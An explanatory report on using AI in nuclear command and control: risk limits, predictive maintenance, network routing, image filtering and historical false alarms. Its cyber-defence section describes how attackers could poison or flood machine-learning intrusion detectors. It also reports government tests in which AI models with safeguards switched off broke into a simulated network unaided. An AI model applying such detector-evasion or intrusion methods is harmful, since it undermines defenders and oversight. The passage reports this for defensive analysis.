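Suppose an AI system reports a false attack once in ten years. The automatic check misses one false report in 1,000, operators miss one in 100 of those that remain, and leaders act on one in 100 of the reports that reach them. These invented numbers give

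$$0.1 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 10^{-8},$$

or 1 in 100 million per year, which is within the limit. But suppose the operators have come to trust the machine and now miss half of the false reports that reach them. The risk rises fifty-fold, to 1 in 2 million per year, five times the limit, even though the AI itself is no worse than before. The military would then have to remove the AI from that role or strengthen another safeguard.

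This example shows the main advantage of a risk limit over a list of permitted functions: it accounts for the safeguards around the AI, which affect the danger as much as the AI does. A rule that only requires a human in the loop doesn't account for how often that human catches mistakes. The limit also applies to any technology, so governments wouldn't have to rewrite it for each new kind of model. It would still have to be very strict, because the risks from different countries add up. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states exactly met it, the combined risk would be almost 1 in a million per year.

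### Whether anyone can measure the probability

The calculation requires data on how often false reports occur, how often each safeguard fails and how much the failures depend on one another. The last is especially hard to determine. If the backup system and the operators rely on the same corrupted feed, they may fail together, and multiplying their separate failure rates would make the system look far safer than it is.

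A country can't confirm such a low probability directly from experience. To show with 95 per cent confidence that accidents happen less than once in 10 million years, it would need about 30 million years without one. Analysts therefore have to build the estimate from the failure rates of the parts. They have long records of use for a pump or a valve. But *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that there have been few nuclear crises from which an AI system could learn. This also leaves analysts with little data for estimating how the system would perform in one.

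Adversaries make the estimate even harder. Unlike a pump, an image-recognition system may become more likely to fail after a foreign intelligence service has studied it. Its error rate in testing may therefore be a poor guide to its error rate against someone who has found a way to fool it.

Martin Hellman has long argued for using risk assessment to study the risk of nuclear war. He writes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that it can give estimates for catastrophes that have never happened and reveal routes to nuclear use that people might otherwise overlook. But he sees "significant challenges" in moving it from nuclear power and spaceflight to nuclear deterrence, and says that a detailed assessment would need much more research.

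Saltini and Pan concede that the method doesn't account well for human error, organisations and safety culture, and that civil regulators have therefore kept some prescribed requirements and several layers of backup. Governments may find that they can't calculate the risk with confidence, or that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. Saltini and Pan think the attempt would still be worthwhile, because it would show that a promise of human control is inadequate by itself.

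The civil precedent is also weaker for AI than for reactors. The Canadian, British and American regulators have decades of experience with these methods, but they do not claim that their chart of AI uses shows how to quantify the risk. The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's announcement of their paper, *New paper shares international principles for regulating AI in the nuclear sector* (2024), repeats the paper's conclusion that agreed AI-specific standards are unlikely in the near future. The regulators would start from existing nuclear standards and consider separately what is unusual about AI.

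Numerical limits have a history in nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable nuclear risks* says a 1957 Sandia report considered what probability of an accidental nuclear explosion would be acceptable. Saltini and Pan's question also covers the judgement of officers and leaders under pressure, which engineers can't test on a bench.

When reliable estimates are missing, one option is to set a deliberately strict limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does this for dangerous abilities in AI models generally, proposing limits well short of the danger point. Another option is to do without probabilities. The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (2024) gives officials a checklist of open-ended questions for finding and reducing risks in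 NC3. A checklist avoids false precision, but two governments could answer the same questions honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

Comparing two designs requires less data than showing that one design meets an absolute limit. In the invented example, the risk rises fifty-fold when operators miss half of the false reports instead of one in 100, whatever the other numbers are. Experiments with real operators could estimate that change and show that a new tool makes the system less safe, even though they couldn't establish that the whole system meets a risk limit of 1 in 10 million.

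The choice of limit would be political as well as technical. Saltini and Pan expect that a country that feels weaker than its rivals may accept more risk from AI to catch up. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI promoters of already using arms-race logic to justify lower safety thresholds.

### The proposed US framework

A policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the US government create a standard framework for assessing these risks. Five bodies would write it: the Pentagon's policy office, its office for nuclear deterrence and chemical and biological defence, STRATCOM, the research agency DARPA, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then put it into practice.

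The framework would include three kinds of tests. Evaluators would measure how often a model invents information, using data similar to what it would process in service, some of which would probably be classified. They would check whether operators rely on the system too much in realistic conditions, including when tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack the system as an enemy might and observe how the software and its operators respond.

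These tests could supply some of the numbers needed for an event tree, especially the rate at which operators miss errors. But the memo sets no pass mark, so officials would still have to decide how many errors are too many. The memo also still sorts uses partly by function, with stricter oversight where a failure could lead directly to escalation. Using AI to model how warheads age is less risky than using it for warning or decision support, though a poorly protected model could leak weapons secrets.

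The memo would also give DARPA and the AI office a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body through which the Departments of Defense and Energy manage the arsenal. The council's current members know the weapons and the military requirements, but none of them focuses on AI. With the new members, the council could consider the risks of AI while it decides what to build.

### How force posture changes the answer

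The same warning software can be more dangerous in one country than in another. Lin argues that assessing AI in nuclear command and control requires considering the country's nuclear posture: its forces, command arrangements, doctrine and strategic priorities.

Lin's main example is launch on warning, which is tempting for missiles in silos because an enemy knows where they are. AI might help by resolving conflicting signals faster, or it might make false warnings more likely. A false warning would be less dangerous if the country had no silo-based missiles, because it would have less need to launch before an attack arrived. Lin takes no position on whether to scrap these missiles.

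A different posture would change the table above. In a country that could ride out an attack and retaliate from submarines, warning assessment would do better on time for review and on limiting the worst failure. The whole-system calculation would also improve, because leaders who don't need to fire quickly are less likely to act on a false report. That lowers the last number in the chain without any improvement in the AI. In some cases, a proposal for better warning software may therefore have to outperform a change in posture, although changing posture is harder politically than it looks on paper.

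Posture can also change in response to AI. Lin notes that submarines are valuable because they are hard to find, and that AI combined with better sensors might make them easier to find. Su and colleagues, at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explain that a country that doubts its weapons would survive a first strike might build more of them, make them more mobile or adopt launch on warning. It would then depend more on its warning system, with less time to check it.

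Several countries already have such postures or may be adopting them. Su and colleagues report that analysts describe both US and Russian forces as "launch on warning" and "launch under attack", and that the United States believes China may be moving towards a similar posture. In 2020, Yang Chengjun, a retired colonel in China's missile force, said that China could retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed. Some analysts think India is building a similar capability, despite its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Su and colleagues found no direct link between AI and these efforts so far, but many of the same governments are exploring AI for early warning.

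Countries that are close together can have even less time. During the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster, but it is far too little time for anyone to review the software's output.

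## Systems in use for maintenance, communications and intelligence sorting

Maintenance, message routing and intelligence sorting meet Lin's conditions better than warning assessment does, partly because companies and conventional forces already use AI for similar work. Their experience gives some idea of how often the tools fail and how serious the consequences are. There is much less public information about AI inside nuclear forces. Most of it is procurement notices, general statements by commanders and remarks by outside experts, so most conclusions about nuclear forces are inferences from similar systems elsewhere.

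### Maintenance and logistics

Mechanics traditionally replace a part after a fixed number of hours, or when it breaks. In predictive maintenance, they replace it when data suggest it will soon fail. Sensors on an aircraft record data such as temperature and vibration, and engineers match years of these readings with repair records. A model learns which patterns came before failures, then estimates the chance that each part in service will fail before its next inspection. C3 AI's *Enterprise AI for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, a page from the company behind the US Air Force's main system, describes the remaining steps. The ground crew uploads the sensor data after a flight, the software raises alerts, and a person checks the evidence for each alert to confirm the part is wearing out.

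Someone still has to decide whether to replace the part. Let $p$ be the probability that it fails before the next inspection, $C_f$ the extra cost of an unexpected failure, and $C_e$ the cost of replacing it early, including the working life thrown away. Early replacement is worthwhile if

$$p \, C_f > C_e.$$

If early replacement costs $10,000 and an unexpected failure costs $200,000 (both invented figures), mechanics should replace the part once its chance of failure exceeds 5 per cent. They will discard good parts if the model overestimates that chance, and more parts will fail in service if it underestimates it. For a nuclear missile, nobody can put a price on an unexpected failure, so the threshold is a matter of judgement.

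The US military was slow to act on such forecasts. *Military Readiness*, a December 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that two decades after the Pentagon's first memo on the subject, the services had started pilot programmes but did not regularly replace parts on the basis of forecasts. Federal Times' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?* summarises the auditors' reasons as weak oversight, a lack of concrete goals and little support among mechanics.

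In 2023 the Air Force made a tool called PANDA its official system for predictive maintenance, as Hardin reported in *Rapid Sustainment Office's CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit*. The Air Force later raised the limit on the PANDA contract from $100 million to $450 million, according to GovConWire's *Air Force Awards $450M Contract Modification to C3 AI*. PANDA could cover aircraft including the KC-135 tanker and the B-1, a bomber that no longer carries nuclear weapons. But DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in August 2026 officials were still trying to find out what data AI maintenance tools need and how gaps in the data might affect the results.

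Defense Daily's *Air Force to Add 12 Weapons Systems for AI/ML-Informed Predictive Maintenance* lists the B-52 bomber, which flies both nuclear and conventional missions, among the aircraft due to join another machine-learning programme. Replacing parts needlessly would be a problem for this fleet because, according to GAO, its mechanics already struggle to find enough parts for the current engines.

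Maintenance needs are harder to forecast for missiles than for aircraft. A transport plane produces new data on every flight, but a Minuteman III, the US land-based nuclear missile, sits in a silo. Its rocket motors burn only once, so engineers have to learn how they age from a few unarmed test launches a year and from motors they test or take apart on the ground.

In July 2026, the Air Force asked companies about an AI agent that would gather Minuteman III data in one place. Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026) reports that the data sit in about 60 disconnected systems, including local hard drives, and that staff spend many hours on jobs such as assessing when parts may need replacing. The agent would draw on design drawings and maintenance records, starting with sensitive but unclassified material. The Air Force's notice gives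 it no role in operating or launching the missiles.

This is a documented plan for AI in nuclear maintenance, but it is far from a working system. GovDash's *MMIII Data Aggregation and Visualization Request for Information (RFI)* explains that the notice was market research, with no contract or funding attached. The Air Force had already tried and failed to centralise the data. It has a strong reason to try again, because delays to the replacement missile could keep the Minuteman III in service until 2050. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* cites a GAO finding that operating the missile that long is feasible but carries significant risks.

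Even the basic records for NC3 equipment need work. OrangeSlices AI's *US Air Force RFI* summarises an Air Force plan for a classified system that would track each item's location, condition and scheduled inspections. The summary describes ordinary record-keeping software, but a model that predicts equipment failures would need this kind of history as training data.

Conventional logistics has moved much faster. During the 2026 war with Iran, technology specialists prototyped dozens of apps alongside the staff of U.S. Transportation Command, which moves American troops and supplies (Vincent 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). Improvising software in wartime may suit logistics, but it would be hard to reconcile with the certification that NC3 systems must pass.

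### One error across many missiles

Lin describes a wrong maintenance forecast as a minor inconvenience, which fits an error that affects one part at a time. But if a whole fleet relies on a single model, the same error can occur across the fleet.

The Air Force has to keep 400 Minuteman IIIs ready to launch. Suppose each has a 2 per cent chance of carrying a serious defect that the model missed. If the errors are independent, an average of eight missiles will have one, and the number will usually be between three and 13. Suppose instead that there is a 2 per cent chance that the model misses a serious defect in a component common to every missile. The average is still eight, but either none of the missiles has the defect or all 400 do.

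In October 2010, a fault that didn't involve AI cut off launch crews in Wyoming from 50 Minuteman III missiles for most of an hour. Investigators blamed a badly installed circuit card in an underground computer. An AI model that gives maintenance advice could spread a mistake further, because its advice would reach every base.

The error would also affect war planning. With the invented values used earlier, a planner who believes that a missile has a 0.9 probability of working calculates a damage expectancy of 0.69. If a hidden defect has reduced that probability to 0.6, the true figure is 0.46, and the calculation would not reveal the difference. The opposite mistake, a false report that most of the force is defective, might persuade leaders in a crisis that they were weaker than they were.

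The Air Force could limit this risk by keeping some missiles on the old inspection schedule and comparing them with the rest, or by introducing the model at one base before the others. Either step would give up some of the savings from predictive maintenance. But maintenance errors develop slowly enough for such comparisons to catch many of them, and that is a better argument for using AI for maintenance than the claim that the errors are harmless.

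### Choosing routes through a damaged network

Route selection is what a nuclear command network would need most after an attack has destroyed part of it. Software can send test signals over every link, measure the delays and errors, and keep updating its estimate of the chance that each link will deliver a message. If the links fail independently, the chance that a message gets through on a given route is the product of the chances for its links:

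$$P = \prod_k p_k.$$

Suppose one route needs both a satellite link and a landline, each with a 90 per cent chance of working, and the other is a radio link with a 70 per cent chance. The first route is better, at 81 per cent. If jamming cuts the satellite link's chance to 50 per cent, that route falls to 45 per cent and the software switches to radio. Finding the best route this way takes only an ordinary algorithm of a kind engineers have used for decades. Machine learning could help estimate each link's chance of working, for instance by recognising jamming early or predicting which link is about to fail.

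The gain would be smallest for the most important messages, because the US military already sends launch orders over several routes at once. In the example, before the jamming, using both routes would give a 94 per cent chance that at least one copy arrives, compared with 81 per cent for the better route alone. Choosing the best route matters more for traffic that is too bulky to send over every route, such as sensor data or a secure video conference.

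An attacker could also exploit the software's choice of links, jamming some or forging reports about their condition to try to steer traffic onto a link that the attacker can watch or plans to cut. Encryption would protect the contents of the messages but wouldn't guarantee that they arrive. Engineers can train the software on everyday faults, but no one has data from a network under nuclear attack, so they would have to simulate the conditions in which the software matters most.

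Hruby and Miller gave their best rating to AI that chooses routes for nuclear messages, but public sources describe it only as a proposal. The supporting evidence comes from civilian networks, which cope with storms and broken cables but seldom have to withstand attacks by a determined state.

### AI in cyber defence and attack

The use of AI is more advanced in protecting the network. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, cite NC3 cybersecurity as one nuclear use of AI on which the Pentagon is still making progress. They don't describe the software, so how it works has to be inferred from civilian systems.

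Older intrusion detectors look for known signs of particular attacks, so they miss new attacks. A machine-learning detector models normal traffic, including which computers exchange data, when and how much. It then scores each new connection by how unusual it is and alerts an analyst if the score passes a threshold.

Accurate alerts are difficult because attacks are rare. A network might have a million connections a day, ten of them hostile. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless connection in 1,000 would produce nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts would be genuine, and tired analysts might start to dismiss alerts. A detector should do better on a closed military network with very regular traffic. In a crisis, however, that traffic would change suddenly as commanders held conferences and moved forces, and false alerts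 would probably increase just when analysts had the least time for them.

The detector also gives an attacker new openings. An intruder can change its behaviour so gradually that the model learns to treat it as normal, a form of the data poisoning that Hruby and Miller describe. It can also set off hundreds of harmless alerts to hide a real one. If the software is allowed to disconnect suspicious equipment, the attacker may be able to make it cut off a healthy radio station. Requiring a human analyst to approve each disconnection could prevent that, but a fast attack might then spread before anyone responded.

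The danger from these weaknesses depends partly on the attackers' skill, and AI attackers improved quickly in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose designers had reviewed its security and left no deliberate way in. On 1 December, the institute announced that both OpenAI models had broken in without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

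GPT-6.2 Astra hacked a network on its own in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. That record implies a success rate of at least 78 per cent on that network, with 95 per cent confidence. Earlier that year, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the best result on an easier network, succeeding in three of ten attempts in tests by the AI Security Institute.

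The test made the attack easier in some ways. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. NC3 also differs from a company's network in having defenders, closed systems and old custom-built hardware that few outsiders have studied. The result therefore doesn't show how likely it is that an AI could break into NC3.

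GPT-6.2 Astra's performance in a UK cyber test undermines the assumption that a careful design review is enough to keep AI attackers out. At $50 for a successful run, an attacker could afford thousands of attempts and would need only one to work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. This increases the risk from every extra NC3 component that an attacker can reach, including AI tools for routing and maintenance.

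The safeguards on commercial models offer limited protection, because a government could build its own model or modify an open-weight model, which it could download. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the leading models by six to ten months in cyberattack tests. The AI Security Institute later found that the gap had narrowed, but cautioned that this didn't show whether open-weight models would match the leading models' most recent jumps in performance.

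Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws before an enemy finds them. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes work on using leading models to protect public-sector networks. A company can often install a repair within days, but NC3 engineers may have to certify a change before they make it. If attackers can find a new flaw in hours, they could exploit it while the repair awaits certification.

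### Sorting images and signals

Satellites and drones collect far more images than analysts can study. An image filter scores each image by how likely it is to show something of interest, such as a missile transporter, and puts the highest-scoring images at the top of the analyst's list. Similar filters for intercepted signals might transcribe and translate radio traffic, then rank it by topic or by how unusual it is.

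Suppose that 100,000 images arrive in a day, 20 of them show something important, and analysts have time for 1,000. If they choose at random, they will probably see none of the 20. A filter that puts 18 of them in the top 1,000 is much better, but it leaves two among the other 99,000. If analysts check another 1,000 of those at random, they have about a 2 per cent chance of finding either one.

The two missing images may not be typical, either. A filter is most likely to miss objects that differ from its training examples, such as a new type of launcher or an old one under a new kind of camouflage, and an adversary preparing a surprise would try to present such objects.

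Project Maven is the best-documented military example. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to use machine learning to identify objects in drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who later wrote about the difference between NC2 and NC3, first led the project. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which displays detections from many sources on one map and helps staff choose targets. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, took over much of the image work.

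Early versions of Maven made many mistakes. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers in one US Army corps identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and only around 30 per cent in snow. The snow figure is the most relevant to nuclear forces, because a tool can work well where its makers collected their data and much worse in another climate.

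Image models have improved greatly since then, but they are still less dependable than their average scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently over repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers across the test, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

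These percentages don't predict the error rate of a military filter. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and they tested general-purpose models, whereas a military filter might do only one job. Still, counting mugs is fairly similar to counting trucks, and *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 questions, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people do easily. A filter that recognises a launcher in one photograph may overlook it in the next. An agency that tests each image only once could miss this inconsistency, and would learn more by repeating the test with small changes in angle, light and weather.

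A missed image does more harm when the people relying on the filter don't know how much it discarded. If analysts know that it discarded 99,000 images, they can treat the absence of flagged launchers as weak evidence that there are none and check other sources. A briefing officer who sees only a map with no launchers on it may conclude that there are none. The filter's output has then influenced a judgement about the adversary, although the filter was only meant to sort images for the analysts.

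Mishra and Reiner describe using image recognition to monitor mobile launchers and submarines, and language software to search diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension. They discuss these uses generally and don't identify a particular filter inside NC3. Maven's record is therefore evidence about the technology and its users in conventional war, but it doesn't show whether nuclear commands use the same software.

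### How far adoption has gone

Published accounts seem to disagree about whether AI is already used in NC3. In January 2025, Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* described nuclear command and control as the one area still off-limits while the US military experimented with AI elsewhere. Eight months later, Mishra and Reiner wrote that narrow AI tools already had supporting roles in NC3, including monitoring, translation, predictive maintenance and training.

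The difference is again partly due to what counts as AI, since Mishra and Reiner include rule-based software. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the existing early-warning systems as semi-automated. Mishra and Reiner's evidence for the list of supporting roles is also weaker than it looks, because they cite a 2023 study by Wehsener and colleagues in which workshop participants named areas where AI might help. Their strongest example is Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that merges data from more than 300 sensors.

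STRATCOM's 2025 statement to Congress suggests that most of the work of adopting AI still lay ahead. The command said that it would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", but that it needed data scientists with the right expertise. It also described opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which it would be unlikely to do if AI were already installed throughout its systems.

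By June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used it to support intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran. Scharre once led the Pentagon group that wrote the department's policy on autonomous weapons, so his assessment carries some weight, but he is now an outsider.

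That same month, The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* cited contracts and commanders' statements to argue that the AI used against Iran was coming to the nuclear arsenal. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the magazine was most concerned with software for predicting an enemy launch and finding missiles to attack before they are launched, much of which could belong to conventional forces or missile defence. In September 2026 the Pentagon was looking for such tools to identify missile threats, according to Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*. A country could keep AI out of its own launch procedures and still use it in ways that alarm another nuclear power.

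Much less is public about Russia and China, beyond CNA's estimate of even odds on Chinese AI for early warning and the Russian writing on radar data that Saltini reviewed. China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, but outsiders learned nothing from this about China's maintenance software or image filters. Hruby and Miller noted in 2021 that AI seemed to be entering nuclear systems more slowly than other military systems, "or perhaps more covertly", and outsiders still can't tell which.

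Secrecy also distorts the evidence from existing systems. Companies advertise their successes, and armed forces rarely publish error rates that would help an enemy. Procurement notices show what an organisation wants, but many projects fail or change before anyone uses them. Auditors can correct some of this, as GAO did when it found that the services had forecasts but seldom acted on them. The public may never see an equivalent report on classified nuclear systems.

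Even complete access would leave a gap in the evidence, because peacetime performance is a poor guide to performance in war. If routing software ran for 1,000 days without losing a priority message, an engineer could be 95 per cent confident that it would lose one on fewer than about three days in 1,000. That estimate would hold only for days like the ones observed, with intact satellites and no enemy jamming. Peacetime data are much more useful for maintenance, since parts wear out in peacetime too.

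## Early warning and the record of false alarms

The best public evidence on AI in warning assessment is indirect and comes from older, rule-based warning systems, which have raised false alarms since at least 1960. That year, a US radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, which led to a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Two later alarms, one American and one Soviet, come up most often in arguments about AI.

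### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a Soviet attack with 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which at the time ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD's staff couldn't tell at once that the warning was false, so they began the checks for a mass attack. An officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior commanders.

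The attack was a simulation. Engineers had been testing NORAD's computers with software that imitated a Soviet strike, and its output got into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and people still tell the story that way, but the National Security Archive calls that account a distortion. NORAD's commander wasn't sure whether a person, a computer or both had made the mistake, and he later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

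*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House papers, includes a report on the incident from Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, to President Jimmy Carter. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars and infrared satellites were working normally and had detected no missiles or launches. Some sensor data went straight to Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon without passing through NORAD's computers, so officers there noticed the contradiction within a minute.

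According to Brown, they conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way. By then at least ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard.

Accounts differ on how far the nuclear forces reacted. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear force had raised its alert level. His report is the closest to the events, but he was defending his own department's system. Accounts also differ on the date of a phone call in which Zbigniew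 Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told in the middle of the night that 2,200 missiles were coming. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, and Kimball places it in June 1980.

### The satellite alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow where officers checked warnings from a new satellite system. An alarm sounded for the launch of an American missile, then for four more.

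In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think sunlight caused the false alarm. The satellite on duty viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb background light. But the date was close to the autumn equinox, and at that moment the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the Sun were in line. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, which were built to detect the glow of a rocket's exhaust. They reconstructed this explanation from the geometry and describe it as a guess.

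Petrov reported a false alarm, although he later said that the satellites had indicated the launches "with the highest degree of certainty". According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he doubted the warning because he expected a real American attack to be massive, he distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

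His main reason was sensible, but it held only because there were few bright clouds. If there had been 50 reflections, he would have had to rely on his distrust of the satellites until the radars could confirm or rule out an attack. It is also unclear how much depended on him. Forden and colleagues think the computers may have sent the warnings on to the General Staff automatically, and they don't know who had authority to launch at the time. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite in a different kind of orbit, so that officers could always view the missile fields from two angles and the same reflection could not affect both views.

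### What a learned system would have done

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin argues that an AI system responsible for merging all the sensor data in 1979 would "almost certainly" have concluded that the attack was real, because a realistic training tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. Someone has to look outside those data to recognise that the attack is false.

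According to Brown's report on the 1979 false alarm, the simulated attack reached NORAD's display but not the lines that carried satellite and radar data directly to the other command posts. Software that compared the display with the data on those lines could have flagged the contradiction in seconds, but not if it received only NORAD's processed output. For catching an error like this one, where a warning tool gets its data therefore matters more than whether it uses machine learning.

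Lin's argument is stronger when the deception is more thorough. If an intruder could put false data on every sensor line at once, a system that merges the sensor data would find no inconsistencies. To detect the deception, it would need outside information, such as the test schedule or a phone call to a radar crew. Engineers could give a modern AI system access to some of this information, although a capable intruder might forge a test schedule too.

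Access to the raw data might not be enough either. In a simulated attack, the satellite and radar data normally agree. A model trained only on such simulations would have no example of one feed showing hundreds of missiles while another showed none, and nobody could be sure what it would output in that case. Its designers would have to anticipate the case and add it to the training data. The officers in 1979 didn't need an example because they knew what the radars should have been detecting.

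In 1983, when sunlit clouds set off a Soviet satellite alarm, software would have had limited data for judging it. Soviet ground radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of an attack and the satellites about 30, so for roughly the first 15 minutes the radars could neither confirm a launch nor rule it out. A model trained on many recordings of sunlit clouds might have learned to reject them, since a reflection doesn't climb and accelerate like a rocket. But the satellites had entered service only that year, so the Soviet military would have had few such recordings. By 2000, Russia had more than 15 years' worth. A model trained on those would have a good chance of recognising sunlit clouds, but would have no such advantage with an unfamiliar cause of false alarms.

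Programmers could also have written Petrov's main reason into the software, as a rule that five missiles are too few for a real attack. An enemy who learned of the rule would know how small a strike had to be to get past it.

A third case shows a limit on what any analytical tool can do. On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more, then land-based ones. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated and, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), blamed a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts test messages formatted like real warnings, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The chip was in the equipment that transmitted NORAD's results, so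 the wrong numbers would still have gone out even if a perfect AI analyst at NORAD had reached the right answer.

Officers recognised the error because the direct sensor feeds showed no missiles, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts received different numbers. Afterwards, NORAD changed the format of the test message and installed a display of what it was sending. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds before alerting the bombers. To prevent another alarm like the one in 1979, the Air Force set up a separate test site for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). NORAD had asked for separate test equipment before that alarm but was refused the money.

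### How much a few incidents can prove

The famous alarms are a tiny part of the record. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences that US officers held about warning data from January 1979 to June 1980:

| Type of conference | Purpose | Number in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conference | Explain a harmless detection or a change to a sensor | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference on a possible threat | Decide whether a detection threatens North America | 147 |
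| Threat assessment conference | Bring in senior commanders and protect the forces | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | Bring in the president | 0 |

Besides the alarms of November and June, the four threat assessment conferences dealt with an old rocket body falling out of orbit and a Soviet training launch from a submarine. GAO thought the military could prevent a repeat of the test-data and chip failures, but that false launch reports of the other kind could recur, because nobody can design a system for every exception. Yet a failure of the preventable kind happened again in March 1980, four months after the test-data alarm, when a simulated target at a new radar site was mistaken for a real one during a test, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980). In 1985, GAO found that false events were still happening.

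This record shows how false alarms can arise, whether from test data, sunlight or a cheap chip. It also shows that people with an independent source of data can catch the error in time, but it can't provide a reliable estimate of how often they will. Although officers got all four threat assessments right, four successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Counting all 147 possible threats lowers the upper limit to 2 per cent, but many of those were probably easy to dismiss.

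The incidents are not a random sample, either. The American ones are known because Congress investigated and officials later declassified papers, and much less is public about Soviet alarms. Every known case ended without a launch, and historians could not study the record as they do now if one had started a nuclear war. No AI system faced the same data, so the officers' success doesn't show that they did better than an AI would have.

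Brown told Carter that the 1979 alarm was reassuring overall, because people had corrected the machine's mistake before it could spread. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, is less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the same officers might have been readier to believe the display if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if relations had been worse. Wright also credits low tension for some of the early scepticism. Hart and Goldwater worried about the opposite mistake, doubting whether officers who had become used to stray data could have dealt with a real attack that began with such data.

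### The chance that an alarm is real

The scepticism had a sound mathematical basis. As with intrusion detectors, real attacks are so rare that most alarms will be false, even from a very accurate system. Let $n$ be the number of harmless events a year that could look like an attack, $f$ the probability that the system mistakes one for an attack, $a$ the expected number of attacks a year, and $d$ the probability that the system detects an attack. Then the probability that an alarm is real is

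$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{a\,d}{a\,d + n\,f}.$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 10,000 harmless events a year and an early-warning system mistakes one in 100,000 of them for an attack. Suppose also that an attack happens once in 1,000 years and the system detects 99 per cent of attacks. The system will raise a false alarm about once a decade and a true one about once a millennium, so an alarm is about 1 per cent likely to be real.

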